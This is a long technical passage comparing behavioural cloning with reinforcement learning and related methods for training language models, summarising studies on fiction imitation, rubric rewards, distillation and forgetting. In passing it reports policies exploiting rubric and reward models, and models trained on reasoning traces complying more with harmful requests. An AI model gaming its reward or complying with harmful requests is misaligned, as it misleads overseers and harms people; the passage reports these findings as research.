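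The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors. They bought each author's books, divided them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe the content of each excerpt. They trained each copy to turn the descriptions back into the author's own text. This is ordinary BC, with the excerpts as demonstrations and GPT-4o's descriptions as prompts. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that fine-tuning used on average 583 times as many tokens as prompting with 20 excerpts.

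The same 28 writers served as expert judges, but none judged their own work. Another 516 college-educated general readers also judged the passages. None of the judges knew which passages came from a model. The table shows how often they chose the model's passage over the human writer's. The shares for prompted models are calculated from the odds ratios that Chakrabarty and colleagues report.

| Judges and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
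|---|---|---|
| Experts, better writing | 27% | 58% |
| Experts, closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, better writing | 57% | 70% |
| General readers, closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

Three experts judged each pair. The majority preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs when the model was only prompted, but preferred the model's passage in 62% of pairs after it was fine-tuned.

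Fine-tuning seems to have removed habits that experts disliked. An AI-text detector identified 97% of the prompted passages but 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted passages, experts were less likely to choose the more detectable ones, and the density of clichés explained about 16% of this effect. After fine-tuning, clichés explained almost none of it. The amount of text by an author made little difference to the results. The median cost of training a model and generating 100,000 words was $81 per author.

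The study does not show that BC is better than RL, because nobody trained a model on preferences for the same task. The prompted models were commercial chat models that had gone through preference training for general use, and the experiment cannot show whether that training caused their clichés. The study also does not show that the models surpassed their demonstrators. The human competitors were skilled writers imitating famous authors, and the researchers left out the famous authors' original passages because judges might have recognised them. Each fine-tuned model also contributed only one passage, which the researchers paired with three human ones.

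The contrast with Gurung and Lapata's failed BC baseline suggests when imitation works well. Each fine-tuned GPT-4o model had one author to imitate, and the goal was to match that author's style. The prompt described the content in detail, so the model mainly had to learn how to express it. The passages were also too short for plot or structure to matter much. In Gurung and Lapata's chapter experiment, a much smaller model had to learn from many authors and invent most of what happened.

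The results also show a risk in collecting comparisons from whoever is available. General readers slightly preferred the prompted models' writing, which the experts clearly rejected. The general readers also agreed with one another barely more than chance. Their kappa on the quality of the prompted passages was 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while the experts' was 0.41. A reward model trained on the general readers' choices would have had very noisy data and might have learned to reward the style that experts disliked. Published books contain expert writers' choices, so a developer can train a model on them without paying experts for new judgements, although authors are contesting in court whether developers may use their books without permission.

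When excellent demonstrations already exist, BC on them is a sensible first step, and comparisons are most useful for teaching what BC doesn't. For summaries of novels, the closest equivalents to such demonstrations are published study guides, such as the professional chapter summaries that Gurung and Lapata used to prepare their inputs. A model could probably learn the style of these guides by imitation. But its prompt would be the novel itself, with no list of what to include, so unlike the fine-tuned GPT-4o models, it would have to choose the content by deciding which events matter.

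## Rewards from demonstrations and imitation of preferred outputs

A developer can infer a reward that scores published books above the policy's own writing, then train the policy on that reward. This method uses the same demonstrations as BC, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the training procedure. BC can also use preference data if people or a reward model choose among several outputs and the policy imitates the chosen ones.

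### Inferring a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward under which the demonstrations are the best possible behaviour. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as BC with a constraint. Both methods make the demonstrations as probable as possible, but an IRL policy also has to be optimal for some reward model. With the usual KL penalty, this means choosing r to maximise

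E[ log π_r(y | x) ], where π_r(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ).

If the reward r can be any function, requiring a policy to be optimal for some r rules out no policies, because any policy π is optimal for the reward β log[ π / π₀ ]. Inverse reinforcement learning can therefore improve on behavioural cloning only if the reward models are simpler than the policies, or if training favours simple reward models. Swamy and colleagues' explanation of RLHF's advantage relies on the same assumption.

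Developers often alternate between training two models. A discriminator learns to tell demonstrations from the policy's samples, and the policy learns to write samples that the discriminator classifies as demonstrations. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), for instance, uses a judge's probability that a text is the reference as the only reward. Developers can refit the discriminator whenever the policy changes without paying for new labels, because they count every demonstration as better than every sample. That assumption becomes false once the policy writes something better than the demonstrations.

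Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived a version that needs no discriminator and no sampling. For each token of a demonstration, the loss is

−log π + λ · ( v + log π − γ · v′ )².

Here π is the probability of the token, v and v′ are the estimated values of the text before and after it, and γ discounts later rewards. The expression in brackets is the reward that the policy implicitly assigns to the token. Setting λ to 0 gives plain BC, while a larger λ makes the probability of each token depend more on what can follow it.

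This brought small gains over BC in ROUGE and accuracy on news summaries and mathematics problems, and made outputs more varied. The gains were larger when the target texts were long or the dataset was small. Adding the policy's own samples to training hardly improved accuracy on the mathematics problems, though it increased variety. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that on-policy practice helps less in text than in robotics because a model cannot take back a token it has written, so it has little chance to learn how to recover from a mistake.

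Sampling also helped produce an informative reward. On Reddit summaries, the reward from a version trained partly on its own samples had a rank correlation of 0.64 with single-word ROUGE, compared with −0.05 for the reward from plain BC. ROUGE is a poor measure of quality, so this shows only that the reward reflected something about the content of the reference summaries.

### Self-play and token-level rewards

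Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) begins with a BC policy. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) sampled the policy's answers to prompts from its BC dataset. They then trained the policy with the DPO loss, using the demonstration as the preferred output, the policy's own answer as the rejected output, and the previous version of the policy as the reference. The new policy generates the answers for the next round.

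Applying SPIN to a 7-billion-parameter model that had already gone through BC raised its average score on a set of public benchmarks from 58.1 to 63.2, and its MT-Bench score for conversation from 5.94 to 6.78 out of 10. More BC on the same dataset did not improve the scores further and sometimes lowered them. With a linear loss, SPIN's average update would reduce to BC's, so the gain presumably depends on the logistic loss and on taking many steps against a fixed set of samples.

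Chen and colleagues proved that SPIN stops at the policy that matches the demonstrators' distribution, which is also where BC would stop with unlimited data and capacity. SPIN can therefore learn more from the demonstrations than BC does in practice, but it has no information about how to exceed them.

The loss also depends only on the gap between the demonstration and the sample, so it can fall while the demonstrations become less likely, as long as the samples' likelihood falls further. *How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model?* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports this in SPIN training. Its alternative, GSIL, classifies demonstrations and samples separately instead of in pairs, and the demonstrations became more likely throughout training. On programming problems, BC solved 26.8%, SPIN 31.7% and GSIL 36.6%. On school mathematics, BC solved 28.1%, SPIN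 28.6% and GSIL 31.8%.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, recovered a reward from BC itself. They saved a copy of the policy halfway through BC, and rewarded each token by how much the second half of training had raised its probability:

r = log π_BC − log π_half.

In one example, they changed a correct wage calculation to multiply by 2.2 instead of 1.2. The wrong digit got a low reward, while the rewards for most other tokens hardly changed. They then trained the BC policy with RL on this reward, using the same prompts. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred each policy's answers to the BC policy's on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. Every method used the same 100,000 demonstrations.

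| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 55.2% | 55.5% | 58.3% | 58.6% |
| GSIL | 58.1% | 56.2% | 59.2% | 60.3% |
| Recovered reward, given once per answer | 57.9% | 55.9% | 46.6% | 65.6% |
| Recovered reward, given token by token | 60.6% | 57.3% | 61.0% | 66.7% |
| Token by token, without subtracting log π_half | 49.8% | 46.6% | 44.5% | 50.6% |

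Log-probabilities are never positive, so without the halfway copy the policy would get a higher reward for shorter outputs. The halfway copy also helps to explain how RL can improve the policy using a reward that contains no new information. With a KL penalty towards the BC policy, the optimum is proportional to π_BC · (π_BC / π_half)^(1/β), which continues in the direction BC was already moving. If the first half of BC raised the probability of the right word to 0.6 and the second half raised it to 0.8, the optimum at β = 1 is about 0.91. Lowering the temperature would also make likely words more likely, but the RL policy still did better than the BC policy when Li, Vu and colleagues varied the temperature for both.

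### A reward built from eight features

Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, chose a simple reward. They described each answer by eight numbers, including its length, its mix of topics and another model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. A logistic discriminator learned from these numbers, their squares and their products to tell demonstrations from the policy's samples. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions from adults and from children, using demonstrations by GPT-5.1. The table shows how often a judge preferred each policy to the original model, excluding ties.

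| Demonstrations | BC | Learned reward only | BC, then learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 57.9% | 64.6% | 65.5% |
| 4,000 | 79.0% | 72.1% | 85.8% |

With few demonstrations, the learned reward worked better than behavioural cloning, as one would expect if a simple reward is easier to learn than a policy. With more demonstrations, behavioural cloning did better than the reward, and combining the two worked best.

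However, the learned reward used ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness from a 27-billion-parameter model, whereas BC did not. When Wiliński and colleagues maximised the average of those two ratings with no learned reward, the policy won 72.4% of comparisons, about the same as with the reward learned from 4,000 demonstrations. The demonstrations may therefore have contributed little to the policies that skipped BC. Their contribution is clearer after BC, where maximising the average rating lowered the win rate to 73.8% while the learned reward raised it to 85.8%.

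### Rubrics that favour expert writers

Meta's RL-XAR applies the same principle to long-form writing. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) first tested whether language models could recognise expert prose. They removed one section from each of a set of well-written computer-science papers and had GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 write replacements of similar length. When the same two models judged the sections, they preferred a model's version to the original in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases. When they graded against a rubric that GPT-5.6 had helped to design, the model's version always won. RL on such judgements would teach a policy to write less like the experts.

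RL-XAR therefore adjusts the rubrics until the expert's text scores higher than a model's. A model receives a paper with one section removed and writes four to six weighted criteria for judging that section. A judge scores the expert's version and a model's version on each criterion. Another model then uses the expert's losses to rewrite the general instructions for producing rubrics. On papers held out from this process, the expert's version went from trailing the model's by an average of 4.2 points out of 10 to leading by 2.8 after five revisions. The process used only eight papers for training and five for validation.

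The first rubrics listed the facts a section should contain, which rewarded models for squeezing a summary of the whole paper into every section. The revised rubrics rewarded leaving out material that belonged in other sections.

The researchers then used the rubrics as the reward for RL on Qwen3.5-27B. For papers, they repeated the procedure, writing new rubrics against the newly trained policy. They also trained policies to continue stories by authors such as Pulitzer and Nobel winners and to write sections of highly rated Wikipedia articles. GPT-5.6, which had not been the judge in training, scored the results on a scale where the expert text gets 10.

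| Task | Before RL | After RL | Best other model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sections of papers | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Continuing stories | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Sections of Wikipedia articles | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 |

These rubrics are close to the ones the policy trained on, so its lead over larger models may partly reflect practice at satisfying them. After the first round of training on papers, the policy scored 11.0 on the rubrics it had trained on, above the experts, but its score on the next set of rubrics fell to 7.0, from 10.4 before any training. A second round brought that score back to 10.4. In small blind comparisons, the researchers preferred the trained model to the original 16 times to 2 on sections of their own papers, and 19 times to 1 on stories.

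The weak result on Wikipedia has at least two possible causes. The policy was given only a title and a section heading, so it had to supply the facts from memory. Li, Jin and colleagues also suspect that the judge used in training was too weak to tell good sections from bad. The quality of the expert texts matters too. Well-written papers scored 1.4 points higher than GPT-5.6 on the learned rubrics, but poorly written ones scored only 0.4 points higher, a gap that leaves little for a policy to learn from.

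**Sentence length and punctuation.** RL on the story rubrics also changed the prose in ways that the rubrics did not penalise. Sentences doubled in length and semicolons became almost ten times as common. To correct this, the researchers wrote a short program that compares 12 such features of the model's text with those of the expert's continuation of the same story. A feature gets full marks if it is within one standard deviation of the expert's value, and progressively fewer marks up to four standard deviations away. They multiplied the rubric reward by the average mark.

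| Feature | Expert | Before RL | Rubric reward | Rubric and program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Paragraphs | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Question and exclamation marks per 100 words | 1.11 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Rubric score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

The correction did not change the rubric score, so the long sentences had not raised the policy's score. The rubrics had only failed to stop the drift. Behavioural cloning would be less prone to this fault because its loss covers every token, including punctuation.

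Li, Jin and colleagues did not train a BC policy on the same expert texts, so their results do not show that training with the learned reward works better than imitation would. Gurung and Lapata's comparison of RL and BC on novel chapters comes closer to such a test. RL did better, but the two methods trained different parts of the system.

### Imitating the best of several samples

Best-of-n fine-tuning is the simplest way to use preferences through imitation. The policy generates n outputs for each prompt, a reward model selects the best, and BC trains the policy on the selected outputs. If the imitation is perfect, a single output from the new policy is as good as the best of n from the old one. Developers then need the extra samples only during training, not every time someone uses the model.

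Best-of-n fine-tuning keeps BC's stable, simple loss but discards much of the reward model's information. In the earlier example, four summaries had rewards of 1.0, 0.8, 0.2 and −0.4, and RL weighted them by +0.80, +0.53, −0.27 and −1.07. Best-of-4 fine-tuning gives the first a weight of 1 and the rest 0, so it ignores the second summary, which is nearly as good, and does not directly make the worst one less likely. It would also imitate the best summary just as strongly if all four were bad.

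Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that the missing negative examples matter. Their BC baseline, which imitated the preferred outputs from a set of comparisons, scored 6.25 on MT-Bench. GSIL, which also reduced the likelihood of the policy's own samples, scored 6.89.

A single round of best-of-n fine-tuning cannot move the policy far, which limits over-optimisation. For n = 4, the KL divergence from the original policy is at most 0.64. Repeated rounds remove this limit, because k rounds of perfect best-of-4 imitation with the same reward model are equivalent to one round of best-of-4ᵏ. In the example with three possible summaries, one round raises the probability of the highest-scoring summary from 20% to 59%, and a second raises it to 97%.

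Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) used this method to train Meta's Llama 2 chat models. The early rounds used it alone, and later ones added PPO on top. Only the largest model generated samples, and the smaller ones imitated its best answers. At first each round used samples only from the round before, and one version became worse at writing rhyming verse. Adding back the best samples from all earlier rounds fixed the problem.

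### On-policy distillation

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model. In the ordinary form, the teacher writes demonstrations and the student learns from them by BC. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probability for each token. Training then minimises

KL(π ‖ π_T) = E[ log π(y | x) − log π_T(y | x) ],

where π_T is the teacher and the average is over the student's own samples. This is close to DAgger, the robotics method, with a teacher model as the expert. The teacher can label every token of a draft in one pass.

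Preferences enter through the teacher. Suppose RLHF has already turned π₀ into the optimal teacher for a reward r, so that π_T is proportional to π₀ · exp( r / β ). Substituting this into the formula gives

β · KL(π ‖ π_T) = β · KL(π ‖ π₀) − E[ r(x, y) ] + a constant.

Minimising the left side is the same as maximising the KL-penalised reward. A student that imitates such a teacher on its own samples therefore solves the same problem as RLHF, without a reward model. It also gets a signal for every token, whereas a reward model usually gives one score for the whole output.

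*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) cites a report by Qwen's developers that on-policy distillation reached a leading mathematics score with about a tenth of the computation that RL needed. This reduction depends on someone having already trained the teacher model. The student model also inherits the teacher's faults, including any that came from exploiting a reward model. The objective does not reward the student for surpassing the teacher, so RL is still the way to improve on the best available model.

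### Why BC usually comes first

RL can only reinforce what the policy already writes. Suppose an output gets a reward only if it follows a required format, and the policy follows it once in 1,000 attempts. With 16 samples per prompt, 98% of groups contain no success. All the samples in such a group get the same reward, so each reward equals the group's average and the update is zero. If BC raises the success rate to 20%, fewer than 3% of groups contain no success. Verma therefore treats supervised fine-tuning as the stage that teaches form.

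A learned reward model's scores for malformed outputs may not be meaningful. Developers usually train the model on comparisons of outputs from a behavioural cloning (BC) policy, so its scores are most reliable for similar outputs. If the policy's samples look nothing like the demonstrations, a discriminator can tell the two apart by trivial signs and gives the policy little guidance. Wulfmeier and colleagues could stabilise adversarial training of T5 models only by starting from a BC checkpoint, and found it very hard to stabilise with PaLM 2 at all.

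The effect of skipping BC depends on what the model can already do. WebGPT needed BC to learn its browser's commands. In Wiliński and colleagues' experiment, skipping BC on 4,000 demonstrations lowered the final win rate from 85.8% to 72.1%, but skipping it on 500 made almost no difference. Their starting model had already learned to follow instructions, so it produced well-formed answers from the beginning. LongWriter-Zero used no BC, even though it started from a base model.

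DeepSeek tried both routes on the same base model (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The first version learned to reason by RL alone, with automatic checks of its answers. It solved hard problems, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For the second version, the researchers used BC on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, followed by RL. They then collected about 600,000 correct solutions from the resulting policy, added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other general tasks, and fine-tuned the base model on all of them. A final round of RL used automatic checks for reasoning problems and, for general requests, reward models trained on preferences.

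Verma's more recent method for training a web-browsing agent adds an offline preference stage between imitation and reinforcement learning (RL). The agent first imitates records of Claude doing the tasks, then learns by DPO from the verdicts of automatic guardrails, and finally trains with on-policy RL in a live browser.

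## How each method carries over to new inputs and tasks

Users will give a policy inputs that its training data did not cover. Researchers use the word "generalisation" for at least three possible results. A policy trained to summarise Reddit posts may also summarise news articles well, which is the same task with new inputs. A policy trained on mathematics may get better at programming, which is a new task. And a policy trained to summarise may keep an old ability, still writing code as well as it did before. A method can do well on one of these and badly on another, and much of the argument over whether BC or RL generalises better comes from studies that measured different ones.

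### From Reddit posts to news articles

Stiennon and colleagues used policies trained only on Reddit posts to summarise articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Labellers rated the RLHF policies' summaries significantly higher than those of BC policies trained on the same posts. The 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF policy did almost as well as a model of the same size fine-tuned on news summaries, although its summaries were about half as long. Ratings rose with length, so it would probably have scored higher with longer summaries.

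The reward model also worked on news summaries. The larger version agreed with labellers about which of two summaries was better in 66.5% of pairs, while labellers agreed with one another in 66.9%.

This is good evidence that RLHF is useful on new inputs, but it doesn't show that RLHF generalises better than BC. The RLHF policy was already ahead on Reddit posts, so it would have stayed ahead on news if both policies had lost the same amount of quality.

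Kirk and colleagues measured how much performance drops on new inputs. They had GPT-4 compare summaries from their Reddit-trained policies with reference summaries, for both Reddit posts and news articles. Best-of-16 won most often on both, followed by RLHF and then BC. All three win rates fell by similar amounts on news, so RLHF did not generalise better than BC on this test.

Best-of-16 and BC got worse by the same amount on news summaries, and the drop seems to have come from the BC policy rather than the reward model. Both methods use the BC policy's samples, so best-of-16 should have lost more if its reward model had also become worse. The reward model's accuracy did fall from 75.8% to 71.6%, but people also agree with one another less often about news summaries than about Reddit ones, by roughly the same margin. This is what one would expect if judging summaries is easier to learn than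 writing them.

But RLHF's lead on news depends on GPT-4's judgement. Kirk and colleagues had people repeat some of the comparisons, using 25 inputs from each dataset. On news, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF summaries to the references 24% of the time and the BC summaries 8% of the time, whereas people preferred each kind 30% of the time. With 25 articles, the human figures could easily be off by 15 points or more, so they neither confirm nor refute the result.

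### Instructions with several steps

Kirk and colleagues also tested existing policies that follow general instructions. The BC policy had learned by imitating an OpenAI model's answers, and the reward model had learned from human comparisons of the BC policy's answers. The researchers used three sets of test instructions. They generated the first in the same way as the training instructions and took the second, AlpacaEval, from a mixture of public datasets. Every instruction in the third had several steps, such as summarising the history of the Cold War, explaining its outcome and then discussing its significance.

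RLHF beat BC on all three. The methods' performance fell by about the same amount on AlpacaEval, though RLHF's win rate against BC rose by about 3.5 percentage points. On the instructions with several steps, RLHF's performance fell much less than BC's. Kirk and colleagues call the overall results mixed. They think RLHF generalises better than BC when the inputs change a lot, and about as well or slightly worse when they change less.

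The evidence that RLHF has an advantage over BC on inputs very different from the training data comes from one test set of three-part instructions. Such instructions call for long, complete answers, and RLHF policies tend to write longer answers than BC policies. Some of RLHF's advantage may therefore come from this tendency.

### A card game and a walk through the city

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) made the best-known claim about the two methods in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which can read images, and two tasks that a program can score.

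In the card game, the model sees four cards and has to combine their values arithmetically to make 24, using each card once. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through real streets. It learned to move using compass directions such as "northeast" and then had to use relative ones such as "slightly left". The prompt always stated the current rule. The researchers also changed what the model saw, from black suits to red ones and from New York to other cities.

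The experiment began with a round of behavioural cloning (BC). One copy of the resulting policy was then trained with more BC and another with reinforcement learning (RL), using equal amounts of computation. The table gives success rates on the changed versions, except in the rows with new direction words, which give the share of individual steps that were correct.

| Change in the test | Before | More BC | RL |
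|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| New card values, cards shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| New direction words, streets described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| New direction words, streets shown as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| New suit colour, cards shown as images | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| New cities, streets shown as images | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

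RL improved every result and BC made every result worse. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% suggests what went wrong with BC. The policy could already use "left" and "right" before the extra training, and it lost that ability during BC. Every demonstration used compass directions, so the policy could reach the same loss whether or not its output depended on the rule in the prompt, and it ended up not using the rule. The RL policy did not need the rule in training either, but it kept the ability to use it.

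Without an initial round of BC, every RL run on the card game failed because the model rambled and the scoring program could not find an answer to score. When the starting policy had too much BC, RL never recovered the performance lost on the new rule. The RL policy could also revise its answer after feedback from the scoring program. RL raised success on the new card values by 6.0 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.5 points with one round.

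### Imitation with longer training and better demonstrations

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Chu and colleagues' demonstrations contained no long reasoning, and that other studies with similar conclusions trained briefly, used uneven data or started from weak models. Its experiments vary these conditions for BC and do not compare BC with RL.

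The researchers had Qwen3-32B solve about 20,000 mathematics problems, writing out its reasoning, and kept only solutions with correct answers. After one pass through this data, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model was much better at mathematics but had gained little in programming and science, and had become worse at following instructions. This reproduced the earlier findings, and on its own would have suggested that imitation does not transfer. But when the researchers continued training to eight passes, performance on many of the other tasks first dipped, then recovered and rose above the base model's. The model's answers became much longer during the dip, when it kept exploring unproductive lines of reasoning, and shortened again as performance recovered.

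Repeating examples helped more than adding new ones. With the number of training steps and the batch size fixed, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on a graduate-level science test, compared with 46.8% for one pass through 20,000. Gekhman and colleagues found the opposite for short factual questions, where long training on unknown facts hurt performance. A model can learn a method from a repeated solution, but repeating an unfamiliar fact mostly teaches it to guess. However, Ren and colleagues found that performance fell broadly when they combined sixteen passes with a high, constant learning rate.

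The next table compares kinds of demonstrations for the same 14-billion-parameter model. A reward model scored the open-ended answers.

| Demonstrations | Mathematics | Science | Programming | Following instructions | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 44.1% | 37.5% | 64.2% | 0.53 |
| Mathematics with full reasoning | 95.1% | 63.3% | 55.1% | 68.9% | 1.42 |
| The same, final explanation only | 82.4% | 48.3% | 40.3% | 71.7% | 2.11 |
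| Number game with full reasoning | 91.5% | 53.0% | 43.8% | 61.3% | 1.36 |
| Lower-quality mathematics solutions | 74.8% | 38.4% | 20.4% | 52.8% | −0.45 |

The number game is Countdown, in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, much as in Chu and colleagues' card game. Training a model to imitate full reasoning about Countdown improved its performance in science and programming, so a narrow task does not by itself prevent transfer. Ren and colleagues think the model picks up habits such as checking a result and going back after a dead end. The last column matters most for hard-to-specify tasks, and demonstrations without the reasoning worked best there. Long reasoning helped with problems that have a definite answer, but short, clear explanations were better examples to imitate for open-ended writing.

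Weaker models gained little or got worse from the same data, sometimes even in mathematics. They copied the length of the reasoning but apparently not its method. Imitating full reasoning also made the stronger models comply with harmful requests more often, which they justified with phrases like "for educational purposes". This loss of safety was much smaller when the demonstrations left out the reasoning. None of the training data was about safety, so the good and bad effects both count as transfer to new tasks.

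### As many solutions as RL sees

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, looked at how much data each method gets. A policy typically writes eight solutions to each problem during RL but usually sees only one during BC. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same mathematics problems with both methods and tested it on twelve other reasoning tasks, from science to planning.

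RL raised the average on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8 out of 100. BC with one correct solution per problem was about as good as RL at mathematics but worse on the other tasks. BC worked better with solutions from the policy that RL had already trained than with solutions from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model. It worked better still with a mixture of 70% from the RL-trained policy and 30% from Qwen3-14B.

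The researchers then gave BC more solutions, in three steps:

- One correct solution for each problem that the policy had solved at least once during RL gave about 10,000 examples. Transfer improved slightly, even though this dataset was smaller than the original.
- As many correct solutions to each problem as the policy had found during RL gave about 39,000. BC now came close to RL on the other tasks.
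- Adding about 98,000 solutions with wrong answers matched the full number that RL had used, about 138,000. BC now did as well as RL.

Wrong solutions may help because many of their steps are right. With 138,000 examples, training on a mixture of 90% from the RL-trained policy and 10% from Qwen3-14B did better than RL.

To explain the effect of more data, Hou and colleagues had a language model label the method used in each solution. Of the 138 methods, a few were very common and most were rare. Larger datasets contained more of the rare methods, and models trained on them used those methods more often, and successfully, on the other tasks. The researchers also proved for a simplified transformer that BC generalises worse than RL when the demonstrations cover too few methods but can match it when they cover enough.

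So BC can transfer as well as RL, but RL is still needed. The best dataset came mostly from a policy already trained with RL, so BC was imitating behaviour first learned through RL.

Transfer scores may also partly reflect how answers are formatted. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the base model scored 9.2, the RL policy 45.7, and the policy that imitated one Qwen3-14B solution per problem 1.1. Guessing would score about 10, so the imitator's answers were probably in a form that the scoring program could not read. This test accounts for about 3 of the 10 points that RL gained on average, and some of that gain may come from better formatting rather than better reasoning.

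*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that read images, also treats the gap as a problem with the data and proposes filtering the demonstrations to close it.

### Forgetting and fresh samples

Two studies directly tested how much each method makes a model forget. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models on one task at a time and measured how performance changed on the other tasks, including mathematics and refusing harmful requests. For BC, the models imitated correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives the gain on the trained task and the average loss on the others, in percentage points, where a negative loss is an improvement.

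| Model and training task | BC gain | BC loss | RL gain | RL loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
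| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Behavioural cloning (BC) was better at teaching the models to follow instructions, but the Llama model lost more performance on other tasks than it gained on this one. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but BC then no longer reached the same performance on the new task.

Chen and colleagues tried to find which difference between RL and BC explains why RL causes less forgetting. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models learning to follow instructions. A simpler RL algorithm that doesn't compare each answer with others to the same question learned less but forgot about as little. The remaining difference was the source of the training texts, which the current policy writes in RL. When the researchers used plain BC but had the current policy write new training answers before each pass through the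 data, keeping only correct ones, the model matched ordinary BC on the new task with little or no forgetting.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reached the same conclusion in a different way. It compared four methods of training on science questions. The methods differed in whether they used fresh samples from the policy and whether they learned from wrong answers. Models trained on fresh samples kept their old abilities better, and learning from wrong answers made little difference. One of the two methods that used fresh samples was BC on the policy's own latest correct answers. A developer can therefore get this benefit of RL without an RL algorithm, as long as there is a way to pick out the good samples.

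### Staying close to the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the benefit to how far the policy moves. In a small experiment, they trained a network to recognise images of digits and clothes, then retrained it to say whether a digit was even or odd. The network could answer with any even digit when shown an even one, so many different policies were perfect. The KL divergence between the old and new policies on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes, whichever method they used. For language models, it accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

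RL changes the policy less than BC does because it reweights answers the policy already gives. Suppose a question has three correct answers, and the starting policy gives them with probabilities of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 and is wrong the rest of the time. Removing the wrong answers and rescaling the correct ones gives probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The KL divergence of this new policy from the starting one is log 2, or 0.69, the smallest possible for a policy that is always right. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under simplifying conditions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward ends at this policy. BC on demonstrations that always give the third answer also produces a policy that is always right, but its KL divergence from the starting policy is log 20, or 3.0.

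When the researchers computed the closest set of labels for the digit task and trained the network on them by BC, it forgot even less than with RL. Training by BC on the outputs of an RL-trained model caused about as little forgetting as RL. Neither result would occur if the BC loss caused the forgetting. Hou and colleagues' best demonstrations also came mostly from a model close to the one being trained.

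Jiang and colleagues give a formula that makes the same point from the side of BC. The BC update equals an RL update in which the policy gets a reward of

1 / π(y | x)

when it happens to write the demonstration y, and nothing otherwise. If the policy would write a demonstration once in 1,000 attempts, the reward is 1,000. BC therefore pulls hardest towards the texts that are least like the policy's own. One remedy that Jiang and colleagues describe multiplies each token's loss by its probability, which removes this effect.

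Chen and colleagues doubt that distance fully explains forgetting, because the two were not always linked in their experiments. They also found that BC on a fixed set of correct answers, sampled once from the starting policy, still caused a lot of forgetting. This is surprising, because filtering out wrong answers gives the closest policy in the example. A likely reason is that the set holds only a few texts for each question, so repeated training pushes the policy towards those texts and away from the many equally good ones it would otherwise write. Drawing new samples before each pass prevents this.

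Chen and colleagues explain why RL forgets less than BC by pointing out that a language model has many separate behaviours. They simulated a policy with one peak of probability for old knowledge and another for the new task. RL moved the new peak into place and barely changed the old one, whereas BC also drew probability away from the old peak. When the policy could have only a single peak, RL forgot more than BC, as one might expect given that BC spreads probability more widely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this explanation and Shenfeld and colleagues' as complementary.

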